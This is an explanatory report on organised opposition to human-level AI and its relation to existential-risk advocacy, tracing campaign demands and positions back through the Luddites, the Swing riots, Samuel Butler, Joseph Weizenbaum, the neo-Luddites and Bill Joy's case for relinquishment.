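# Organised opposition to building human-level AI, and how it relates to existential-risk advocacy

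## Who opposes human-level AI, and what they ask for

Opponents of human-level AI believe that no one should build a machine that rivals human intelligence, or that no one should build one yet. They include illustrators, nurses, clergy, trade unionists and computer scientists, who often agree on little else. Resistance to machinery has a long history, and the best-known example is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Human-level AI is a more unusual target because experts dispute whether it already exists, and some opponents expect it to kill everyone.

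### The basic terms

Human-level AI is a machine that matches people across most intellectual work. It could draft a contract, debug a program, plan an experiment and learn an unfamiliar office job about as well as a competent person. Most writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001.

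There is no agreed test for human-level AI, often called AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts psychological tests to score AI systems in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. Models have improved a great deal since. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same as a personal opinion. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). People who demand a halt "before AGI" can therefore disagree about whether AGI already exists.

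A superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Campaigners often mention it alongside human-level AI because a machine that could do an AI researcher's job could help design its own successor.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a future in which people survive but never again control their own affairs. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered.

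This report distinguishes risk advocates from opponents, though many people are both. A risk advocate works to reduce existential risk from AI, whether or not they want development to halt. An opponent wants human-level AI or superintelligence to stay unbuilt, for now or permanently, whatever their reason.

### When disapproval becomes a movement

Scholars use "social movement" to mean, roughly, a group with a shared demand, a lasting organisation, repeated public action and an identified adversary. Suppose cars go too fast past a primary school with no safe place to cross. Parents complain separately for years, and although nearly everyone disapproves of the speeding, the council can ignore them because there is no one in particular to answer. They become a movement when thirty of them form a group with a name and a treasurer, ask for a crossing with lights, demonstrate at the kerb every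 month and send every letter to the same highways committee.

Scholarly definitions of a social movement differ more in wording than in substance. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow, in *Power in Movement*, lists collective challenge, common purpose, solidarity and sustained interaction with opponents or authorities. The sociologist Charles Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, centres his definition on a campaign that outlasts any single petition or meeting and involves at least the people making a claim, its target and a watching public. In his account, participants also have to show that they are worthy, united, numerous and committed, for example by wearing yellow vests or turning up in the rain. Donatella della Porta and Mario Diani, whose definition appears in the Commons Library's collection *What is a social movement*, insist on conflict with "clearly identified opponents".

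Tilly also warns that people apply the phrase "social movement" to any popular cause they like, because it flatters, and that they mistake the organisations for the movement or talk as if a movement were one person with one mind. When the American campaign group Irreplaceable announces that it is building a movement, that does not establish that a movement exists. In *Our Plan*, the group itself describes public anger over AI as fragmented, "a comment here, a complaint there", and proposes to turn it into enough political power to win federal legislation. An opinion poll can show that people are angry, but not that they will keep taking part in a campaign.

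### The ladder of demands

Campaigners ask for five main things, which form a rough ladder from weak to strong.

Regulation lets development continue but sets rules for how companies build, test or sell AI. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, is a very light version. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and Common Dreams notes that compliance would be voluntary. The petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), from the campaign group WeMove Europe, is stricter. It would make companies prove that their most powerful systems are safe before building them, which would work as a halt if no company could supply the proof.

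A slowdown lets development continue at a lower speed. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a statement that popular video creators are promoting, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that some of the industry's own staff asked the US government for help with a plan for a slowdown, rather than for an immediate one.

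A pause is a halt that ends when stated conditions are met. In October 2024, PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, proposed that no one train a system more powerful than GPT-4 until developers knew how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). Existing models could stay in use, and the writer Robin Sloan argues that businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb what they already have. Such thresholds can quickly become outdated. Companies now sell models far stronger than GPT-4, so the same proposal today would bar them from training another model as good as their current ones.

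A freeze would hold AI capability at its present level. The word is the slogan of a US campaign in 2026, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* invokes the 1982 movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. A pause is defined by the condition that ends it, but "Freeze AI Now" includes no such condition. That makes it a stronger demand than a pause, at least on paper, since anyone who wanted to restart development would have no agreed condition to appeal to. It also lets some supporters read it as a long pause and others as a ban. Irreplaceable's own demand varies, since its plan asks politicians in 2028 to endorse "a slowdown".

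Stop AI, a civil resistance group, wants governments to ban AGI permanently. Its reasons include extinction and mass job loss.

The wording of a petition is a poor guide to whether it asks for a pause or a permanent ban. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published a statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting it: broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. These conditions make the prohibition a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combine a pause and a permanent ban in one bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on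 superintelligence and a pause on other advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules.

Which systems a ban covers matters as much as how long it lasts. The preamble to the 2025 statement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar set a much lower threshold in their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their definition amounts to human-level AI, since it includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. If Brockman is right about GPT-6 Astra, the ban would arguably cover a product already on sale, and the bill would have a new agency supervise the destruction of any system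 covered.

### Two questions and four people

The ladder sorts demands but not the people who make them, because two people can sign the same petition for incompatible reasons. A better way to sort people is to ask whether they think development should stop now and whether they would build human-level AI if researchers showed it to be safe. The four people in the table are invented, but many real people hold each position.

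| | Would build it if researchers showed it to be safe | Would refuse it even then |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop now** | Owen, a safety researcher: stop until it is safe | Ruth, an illustrator who lost her work to AI: stop, and never build it |
| **Do not stop now** | Leila, a safety worker at an AI laboratory: continue carefully | Gordon, a critic of the industry: there is nothing to halt, but he would refuse it anyway |

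Ruth drew book covers for twenty years, until her publishers began to generate them with AI. She has read about the risk of human extinction and finds it plausible enough, but she marches because she objects to a machine doing every illustrator's job, even if it is perfectly safe. An undated petition, *Stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, makes a political version of her case, which also doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. It argues that ordinary people won the vote and better working conditions by withholding their labour, so people whose labour nobody needs will lose their political voice.

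Owen tests AI models for a non-profit and thinks nobody knows how to control a system much cleverer than its makers. His father has Parkinson's disease, and Owen would like such a system to exist one day, so he wants only a temporary pause in development.

Leila shares most of Owen's fears. She thinks that if her employer stopped alone, a less careful rival would take the lead, so she stays and tries to make the next model safer. She would welcome a way to slow everyone down. In a passage Sloan quotes, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, similarly says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing.

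Gordon thinks the industry is selling a text predictor as a mind. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports the view of critics like him that talk of doom is another form of hype and that society should attend to the technology's human-scale effects. Gordon sees a campaign to halt superintelligence as free advertising for the industry, but he also says he wouldn't want a thinking machine if one were possible. His position has become harder to hold as the models have improved. If he changed his mind about what they can do, he would move up to Ruth's cell rather than across to Leila's.

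Of the four, Owen and Leila are risk advocates. Owen, Ruth and Gordon oppose human-level AI, though Gordon opposes it in principle and will not march against it. Only Owen belongs to both groups. A count of opponents will therefore always include many people with no particular interest in existential risk, and a count of risk advocates will include many who work at the companies Ruth pickets.

The table records answers and not motives, so some people fit their cells imperfectly. Stop AI belongs in Ruth's cell, but its central argument is about safety. It argues that no experiment could show that a system smarter than all of humanity will stay safe for ever, so no one should ever build it. This in effect rejects the second question. Leila's cell also includes people who are not risk advocates in any useful sense. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, posted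 on LessWrong, a forum where many risk advocates write, wolajacy (2026) accepts a moderate existential risk and still opposes a pause. On this view, progress depends on a surge of investment that would be very hard to restart once it stopped.

For now Ruth and Owen can work together without much trouble. Nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe, so a ban until it is safe and a permanent ban would require the same law this year. Organisations with similarly mixed concerns already sign joint statements. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI.

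If, after a ten-year pause, most researchers agreed that they could build the machine safely, Owen's condition would be met. He would want the pause to end, because people the machine might save, perhaps including his father, would die with each further year of delay. Ruth would still want to turn the pause into a ban. If both had signed the 2025 statement, Owen would campaign to win the public buy-in that its second condition requires, and Ruth would campaign to prevent it. Some signatories already have reasons that safety alone would not satisfy. In *The perpetual technological cage*, one writes that they signed because, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits.

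The quarrel could become bitter, because Owen's definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A ban that permanently prevented a safe superintelligence might count as such a loss, so Owen could come to see his old ally's demand as an existential risk. wolajacy already thinks such a ban would count, and calls never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

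Strain might also come much sooner, from Ruth's side. She would refuse any settlement, but many of her colleagues would accept licence fees for their drawings and a limit on generated covers, which the companies could afford. Owen would then lose a good part of the crowd, and AI would be no safer.

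## The Luddites, 1811 to 1817

Ruth's colleagues, who would settle for licence fees and a limit on generated covers, want something close to what the first Luddites wanted. The Nottinghamshire knitters who began breaking frames in 1811 had worked machines all their lives. They quarrelled with their employers over what the machines made and how much the work paid.

### Three trades in a slump

Britain was at war with Napoleon and blockading the ports he controlled. The United States retaliated in 1809 by closing its own ports to British ships, and the textile districts lost much of their American trade. Poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 raised the price of bread just as work grew scarce. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, describes the outbreaks that followed as a mixture of local protests that took place in the same slump and shared the Luddite name but had quite different aims.

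Framework knitters around Nottingham made stockings on frames that most of them rented from merchants called hosiers or from speculators, and they owed the rent even when they had no work. Piece rates were falling, and employers were taking on women and extra apprentices at lower pay. The knitters also hated "cut-ups", cheaper stockings that were cut and sewn from flat sheets of cloth made on wide frames. A proper stocking came off the frame as a tube. Knitters had long used wide frames for pantaloons without complaint, but they objected to using them for stockings, and believed that a charter from Charles II allowed them to destroy frames that produced fraudulent goods.

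The Yorkshire Luddites were croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears. The shearing frame mechanised this work and threatened to eliminate their trade. In Lancashire and Cheshire, weavers attacked steam-powered looms, which had only just become profitable, and their protests overlapped with food riots and radical politics.

### Petitions, letters and hammers

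Workers had few lawful ways to press their case. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, it also repealed many of the laws that had regulated wages and apprenticeships, despite repeated appeals from workers. One weavers' petition supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures.

The Nottinghamshire protests began early in 1811, when knitters in the village of Arnold removed the jack-wires from frames they objected to, which stopped the frames without damaging them. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. The hosiers would not give way, and on 11 March knitters demonstrated in Nottingham. Later that day a crowd in Arnold broke 50 or 60 frames. Two weeks later a meeting of hosiers condemned the violence and recommended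 a return to the old prices, which kept the peace until the autumn.

When attacks resumed, employers began to receive letters from "Ned Ludd". One, sent to a hosier named George Rowbottom, contained a drawing of a gallows and an order to give out no work unless it was "full price full fashion". According to legend, Ludd was an apprentice who, when his master told him to "square his needles" (adjust his frame), flattened the mechanism with a hammer instead. He was an odd choice of hero, and Randall suspects the knitters were laughing at themselves. The name soon spread to trades unrelated to stocking-making. In Gloucestershire, a 15-year-old employee turned out to have written a threatening letter signed "E. LUD".

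The raiders worked in small groups, blackened their faces, posted sentries and fired a pistol to signal a retreat. After one Yorkshire raid the leader called the roll by number, so that nobody had to use a name. Delegates from the Midlands visited workers in the north, and magistrates suspected a plot to overthrow the state. Historians still disagree about how far the contacts went beyond ordinary requests for support. The Luddites had a shared demand, a clear adversary and sustained action, but they could hardly display their numbers, as Tilly expects a movement to do, because anyone they recruited might identify them in court.

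The Luddites chose their targets with some care. On 10 November 1811 a party attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell, where a defender shot one of them dead. The others forced their way in and broke every wide frame but left the standard frames alone, though they also smashed the furniture in revenge. Later that month Luddites broke standard frames too, if the knitter was working at cut rates, and sometimes because the knitter was a woman. Not all their victims were rich. George Ball of Lenton was himself a framework knitter, and a reward poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest* offers £200 for the men who struck him and broke five frames in his house.

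Hosiers and workmen negotiated throughout. Some hosiers agreed to raise their rates that November, and the workmen published a letter of thanks listing the firms that had signed, whose frames were presumably then safe. Other hosiers ignored the agreement, which nobody could enforce, and frame-breaking resumed.

In Yorkshire, machine-breaking began in February 1812. By early April most of the small workshops around Huddersfield had lost their shearing frames or taken them down, so the Luddites turned to the large mills. On 12 April they attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where soldiers were waiting behind stone breastworks, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. Later that month Luddites shot and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall. In Lancashire, guards at a mill in Middleton killed five rioters, and a crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton with about 170 steam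 looms inside.

### Troops and gallows

The Victorian Web puts the damage at about 1,000 machines between March 1811 and February 1812, worth between £6,000 and £10,000, while Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking* counts just over 800 frames. Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952) puts the number of troops sent against the Luddites at 12,000, well above the force that Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Klein gives 14,000. Popular accounts often turn the comparison into a claim that more soldiers faced the Luddites than faced Napoleon in Spain, which doesn't follow, because Wellington's army had grown a good deal by 1812.

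Frame-breaking already carried up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. In March 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime, after one minister argued that peace would be "cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives". Lord Byron asked the House of Lords, "Is there not blood enough in your penal code?" The town clerk of Nottingham worried about losing his informers, who had told him they would stop talking if their evidence could hang a man.

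The new law achieved little as a tool of prosecution. The Nottingham court that spring had to use the old law, because the offences predated the new one, and it transported five men. Most of the hangings took place in Yorkshire. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, three of them for Horsfall's murder, according to History Revealed's *Your guide to the Luddite movement*. Klein puts the total number hanged at two dozen, including a boy of 16 who had acted as a lookout.

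With troops everywhere, the knitters went back to Parliament. Their committee, led by Gravener Henson, petitioned for a law to regulate the trade. In April two men hurt the knitters' cause by shooting and wounding a hosier who was said to have cut two women's wages and told them to complain to Ned Ludd. A parliamentary committee did eventually examine the knitters' case, and for a while they had some hope of success. But sporadic disorder in the county strengthened the hosiers' position, and in July 1812 the Lords rejected what remained of the bill. Nottinghamshire was quiet by then, but occasional outbreaks continued elsewhere until 1817, including a raid on a Loughborough lace factory in 1816.

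### Blind rage or bargaining

Hobsbawm was replying to historians who saw Luddism as mindless. One respected book had called it a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie", a reference to a French peasant revolt of 1358. An EBSCO encyclopedia entry still describes workmen taking up arms "against the Industrial Revolution", to little effect.

Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters were scattered across dozens of villages and had no strike funds, so an employer could easily find someone else to do a striker's work, but nobody could work a broken frame. Hobsbawm's best evidence is an 1814 letter from the Nottingham town clerk. The knitters were then on strike against a firm whose workers mostly owned their frames, so they could hurt it just by withholding their work. Most hosiers, though, controlled their workers by owning the frames and renting them out,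 and the clerk thought breaking frames was probably the most effective way to coerce these hosiers.

In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson described Luddism as a crisis that came when Parliament dropped its old protective laws and imposed the free market "against the will and conscience" of working people. The journalist Brian Merchant brought a similar reading to a wide audience in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), which presents the Luddites as forerunners of workers now in conflict with technology companies.

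The Nottinghamshire evidence favours Hobsbawm's view of machine-breaking as bargaining. The knitters spared frames whose work was paid at a fair price, and the attacks died down when hosiers made concessions. But "bargaining" describes the town better than the countryside, since Griffin accepts a recent argument that trade-union methods mattered much less in the villages.

Yorkshire fits the theory less well. The croppers wanted the shearing frame gone. They judged correctly that it would leave them with no work at all, so it is hard to see what wage offer could have satisfied them. Hobsbawm allowed for this by treating hostility to labour-saving machines as a second kind of wrecking, though he thought it surprisingly weak in practice. The wrecking was still selective. At Honley the Luddites broke James Brook's one shearing frame, which he had already dismantled in fear of them, but left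 his other shears undamaged.

### Whether machine-breaking worked

Nobody has shown that the Luddites stopped industrialisation, and Hobsbawm says they could not have. They did win smaller concessions. Some Nottingham hosiers raised the rate for black silk stockings by sixpence a pair, and the Middleton firm announced that it would stop using its looms. Earlier machine-breakers had sometimes delayed new machinery for years. Protests in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept the spinning jenny, which spun many threads at once, out of general use there until the late 1780s.

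The most successful case came in 1830, when farm labourers across southern and eastern England attacked threshing machines. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income when it was done by hand with a flail. A horse-powered machine did the work of about five people. The attacks became known as the Swing riots, after letters signed "Captain Swing".

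Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those recorded in farming surveys, and compared the results with riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes where they found a machine and 13.6% where they found none.

That gap could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected purchases but had no other connection with riots, and chose soil type. Early threshers were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers tended to grow on lighter soil, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines. Those parishes also had fewer riots in 1830, though not in earlier decades. This method gave an estimate of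 6.4 to 6.6 more riots for each extra machine, while a simple comparison with the same controls gave roughly 0.4.

The larger figure probably overstates the effect of a single machine. Labourers attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but threshers were advertised in only 36 of these, so each machine in the data may stand for several that were not advertised in the newspapers. The evidence that machines caused riots is stronger than the evidence for how many they caused. The link was about a third as strong in parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, perhaps because labourers there could leave for other work.

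Punishment was harsher than in 1812, with 19 executions and 505 people transported. Yet Griffin reports that in many districts threshing machines did not come back into general use until about 1840. A working-paper version of the same study, Voth and Caprettini's *Rage Against the Machines* (2017, revised 2019), found that in the two decades after the riots, a parish at an average distance from them adopted 42% more labour-saving machinery than one where riots had occurred. In the first of those decades, the more distant parish was also home to a third more inventors. The two economists left this result out of the published article. It should be treated with some caution because they again counted machines from advertisements, and a farmer who feared arson had good reason not to advertise a thresher.

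Swing succeeded partly because many farmers barely wanted the machines. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers were leaving them out for the crowd to break, and the radical journalist William Cobbett argued that the machines did not pay. Cartwright, by contrast, had staked his business on machinery and slept behind a barricade. AI companies have invested far more than he did and are unlikely to let protesters destroy their equipment as the farmers did.

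### Luddites and opponents of human-level AI

A knitter in 1811 could point to a wide frame, name its owner and say what it had done to his wages. Opponents of human-level AI are mostly arguing about a future machine, so they have to rely on forecasts, unless Huang and Brockman are right that it has already arrived. That makes their case harder to prove, but they have a reason to start early. Hobsbawm observed that employers usually introduced machines in good times, when few people minded. By the time a slump came, new workers were running the machines, and the former workers could do little except smash them from outside. People who wait for human-level AI to take their jobs before they object may be in the same position.

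The Luddites could also walk to their targets. Even so, their local victories in Yorkshire did not save the trade, because the fortified mills kept undercutting everyone else. Small master dressers had reluctantly bought shearing frames to keep up with larger rivals, much as Leila stays at her laboratory because a less careful competitor would overtake it. That competitor may be on another continent. Closing every AI laboratory in California would leave the Chinese ones running, so many opponents want an international agreement. For the same reason, breaking machines would be a poor way to get what they want, even if it harmed nobody.

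The demands differ too. The Nottingham knitters had no objection to the frame itself, so a hosier could settle with them by paying the old rates and giving up cut-ups. Owen and Ruth want a machine not to be built, and no payment would meet that demand. The croppers are the closer precedent on this point, and they found no compromise either.

The Luddites feared hunger, which did not threaten their employers. Extinction would kill the owners of AI companies along with everyone else, so Owen can at least appeal to their self-interest. He is less likely to get the protection that whole villages gave the Luddites, whose neighbours could see that they were short of food. The history is more directly relevant to people who fear for their jobs. If threshing machines caused less unrest where labourers could find other work, human-level AI might cause a great deal of it, because it would compete for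 most kinds of office work at once.

"Luddite" therefore suits some opponents of AI better than others. Illustrators who want payment and limits resemble the Nottingham knitters, while Ruth, who would refuse the machine on any terms, is more like the croppers. Owen resembles neither group, since he has no trade to defend and hopes that someone will build the machine one day. The word is unfair even to the original Luddites when it means people who hate technology in general, though that meaning describes the neo-Luddites who took up the name in the 1990s more accurately.

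## Calls to renounce thinking machines, 1863 to 2001

Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, was among the first writers to suggest that people should fear machines because they might one day think. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius". The letter ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. Butler was probably joking, at least in part, but later opponents have made much the same argument in earnest.

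### Butler's evolutionary argument

Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* four years earlier, and Butler applied it to machinery. He wrote that machines have ancestors, and that one could trace the engines of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, back to the lever. People select among machines by keeping the useful ones, he argued, and this works much faster than natural selection does among animals. Machines were also getting better at regulating themselves, and Butler expected this power to do for them what intellect had done for humans. He predicted that machines would come to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and would treat them well because they would need people to feed and repair them. Butler answered the objection that destroying all machinery was impossible by saying this only proved "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

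Butler rewrote the letter twice before it became part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as he recalls in a preface to the book. Erewhon is a country behind a mountain range, and its people abolished advanced machinery centuries ago. The narrator translates the treatise that persuaded them, "The Book of the Machines", whose author responds to the obvious objections.

One objection is that machines have no minds. The author answers that the earth was once a hot ball without life, and anyone who had seen it then would have sworn that consciousness could never arise there. He fears how quickly engines are changing compared with animals, not any existing engine. He answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by saying that red clover can't either unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, and that humans may play the same role for machines.

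His most interesting argument is that machines could gain control without any of them wanting it. He is answering people who think machines will always be servants because their owners scrap any that stop being useful. He agrees that owners do this, but says they come to depend on the useful machines they keep, and whoever refuses an improvement loses to a competitor who accepts it. He reckons that people who lost all their machines, and the knowledge of how to make more, would be extinct in six weeks. He therefore asks his countrymen to destroy only the inventions of the last three hundred years, while they still can.

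The Erewhonians decide to destroy all machines invented in the previous 271 years, a limit that just includes a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, over which they had long argued. Civil war follows between machinists and anti-machinists, and by some accounts it halves the population. The anti-machinists invent several new weapons during the war, win it, burn the engineering books and wipe out all opposition.

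Butler also presented the opposing case, through another Erewhonian who argues that machines are extra limbs, so that a spade is a longer forearm and a man is a "machinate mammal". In his prefaces Butler denied that he was laughing at Darwin and hinted that his real target was the misuse of analogy. He is therefore difficult to count as an opponent of thinking machines, but some of his readers have treated him as one. Sci Phi Journal traces the "Butlerian Jihad" in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* to him. This crusade against computers leaves behind the commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

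Few of Butler's contemporaries seem to have shared the fear. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no popular dread of technological catastrophe in the period, and the closest thing was worry about Britain's coal supply.

### Weizenbaum's forbidden tasks

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised an objection that, unlike the one in Butler's treatise, does not depend on a forecast of what machines will become. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by rephrasing people's remarks as questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people ought not to give computers some tasks, even if computers can do them. According to RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, he also thought that scientists ought not to do certain kinds of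 research.

Weizenbaum would have refused to let a program settle custody disputes, even if it matched an experienced judge on every measure. A computer has never been a parent or a child, and he believed that its intelligence, however great, would remain "alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*). Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, quotes Weizenbaum's rule that computers must not replace people where the work involves respect, understanding or love. Weizenbaum also regarded a program's show of sympathy as a deception. The losing parent would also find it hard to argue with the program's verdict, a difficulty that Weizenbaum had foreseen by 1972, according to *The Limits of Computation*.

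Weizenbaum offered two tests for what to refuse. He said people should reject projects that would disgust any civilised person, such as wiring an animal's brain to a computer, and projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, such as automatic speech recognition. Stephen Downes, a writer on education, finds these tests weaker than the general case for moral limits on science, and there are good reasons to agree. People disagree about what is disgusting, and the second test would have ruled out the printing press. Weizenbaum's specific worry that governments would use speech recognition to eavesdrop on everyone was more reasonable than the test.

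Like Ruth, the illustrator who would refuse even a perfectly safe machine, Weizenbaum had objections that safety research could not resolve. But he mostly wanted to forbid particular uses, and such a rule is hard to apply to human-level AI because the same system could do a company's accounts and comfort a widow. Someone would have to police what people asked it to do.

### The neo-Luddites

In March 1990 Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990) in the *Utne Reader*, an American magazine. She had just written a book about people injured by pesticides, asbestos, radiation and contraceptive devices. She saw them as victims of a way of thinking that valued efficiency and growth above communities and nature. The manifesto called for dismantling six kinds of technology: nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic, genetic engineering, television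 and computers. Glendinning (2012) later recalled the period as more given to "bold language".

She insisted that neo-Luddites were "not anti-technology", and she wanted solar power, organic farming and tools that their users could understand. But her programme would also have abolished television and the computer, which went far beyond anything the Nottingham knitters asked for. She argued that making and using computers caused disease, and that computers concentrated political power and cut people off from direct experience, but she did not mention the possibility that they might think.

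The writer Kirkpatrick Sale became the movement's historian. In his survey, which circulates as Crow's Nest Distribution's *The Neo-Luddites*, he counts as neo-Luddite almost anyone who resisted a modern technology or the companies behind it, from French farmers burning hay bales to saboteurs sinking whaling ships. Far fewer people accepted the label. In 1993, a San Francisco foundation brought some of them together in a loose group of writers and activists, and Sale thought there might be several dozen more of similar standing. He admitted that neo-Luddism was "not yet an ordered movement". One member tended to think that technology is inherently evil and spread this view by e-mail and laser printer.

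Their best-known gathering was the Second Luddite Congress, held in a Quaker meeting house in Barnesville, Ohio, in April 1996, although there had never been a first. Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress* describes 250 delegates, children playing around the sessions, and a man who confessed that he worked for an engineering firm. Police had arrested the anti-technology bomber Theodore Kaczynski only days before, and the delegates knew that outsiders would be suspicious of them. They called for a "Revolution of Hearts" and trusted small communities to decide together which machines to accept. A village that can reject television for itself still has little power over a thinking machine built elsewhere.

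### Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy was much harder to caricature as a Luddite because he had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and written widely used software. He tried out his argument in a short talk in October 1999, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, and published it at length in *Wired* magazine as *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

Joy began to worry in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that humans would become robots or merge with them. Joy had assumed that intelligent machines were very far off, but after learning of advances in molecular electronics, he came to expect computers a million times as powerful as a personal computer by 2030, enough to make an intelligent robot possible. He was also shaken by a passage in Kurzweil's new book that turned out to be by Kaczynski. Much like Butler's Erewhonian, Kaczynski described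 people relying on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

Joy's central claim was that robots, engineered germs and microscopic machines might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Robots that built improved copies of themselves would in effect be a new species. To show what a superior competitor can do, Joy cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that northern mammals wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining the Americas. Joy also warned that nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule, might produce artificial bacteria that reduced all life to dust in days.

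Building an atomic bomb required rare materials and large installations. Joy thought that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would eventually require only knowledge, so a small group could use them to cause a catastrophe. Companies were developing all three for profit, and nobody profited from publicising the dangers.

Joy considered and rejected two ways to escape the danger. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might take the danger with them. Defensive shields could be as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop, since a nanotechnological immune system for the planet might attack the planet itself. He instead proposed relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop a technology that people could develop. This meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which would restrict research as well as products, though he never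 specified which research.

Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent for renouncing a technology. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. According to Joy, the government realised that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so its own work would arm its enemies. International treaties banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

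Joy thought inspectors could verify relinquishment, though not easily. Atomic tests had been simple to detect because they released radioactivity. The new technologies were commercial, so inspectors would have to enter private laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and companies would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would have to take something like a doctor's oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy also said that verification generally gets harder as banned work gets harder to distinguish from permitted work.

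### Narrower alternatives

Technology enthusiasts replied quickly. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accused Joy of ignoring earlier work on the subject and called his idea of relinquishment unrealistic.

Kurzweil took the dangers more seriously. In his replies to Joy, and later in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that giving up whole fields would sacrifice cures for disease and require something close to a totalitarian state. He also argued that it would drive research underground, leaving the work to the least responsible people and nobody to develop defences. He accepted only "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as an agreement among nanotechnologists never to build a device that can copy itself in the natural environment. Joy could support limits of this kind too. In 2005 the two men condemned the decision to publish the genome of the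 1918 influenza virus because they saw it as a recipe for terrorists.

Under Kurzweil's version, people would give up much less, so they are more likely to agree to it. By Joy's own rule, though, it is harder to verify. An inspector can tell whether a nanotechnology laboratory exists by visiting the site, but she has to understand its designs to tell whether it is developing a device that could survive outdoors. Similarly, a rule against building dangerous AI is harder to verify than a rule against building any AI above a certain size.

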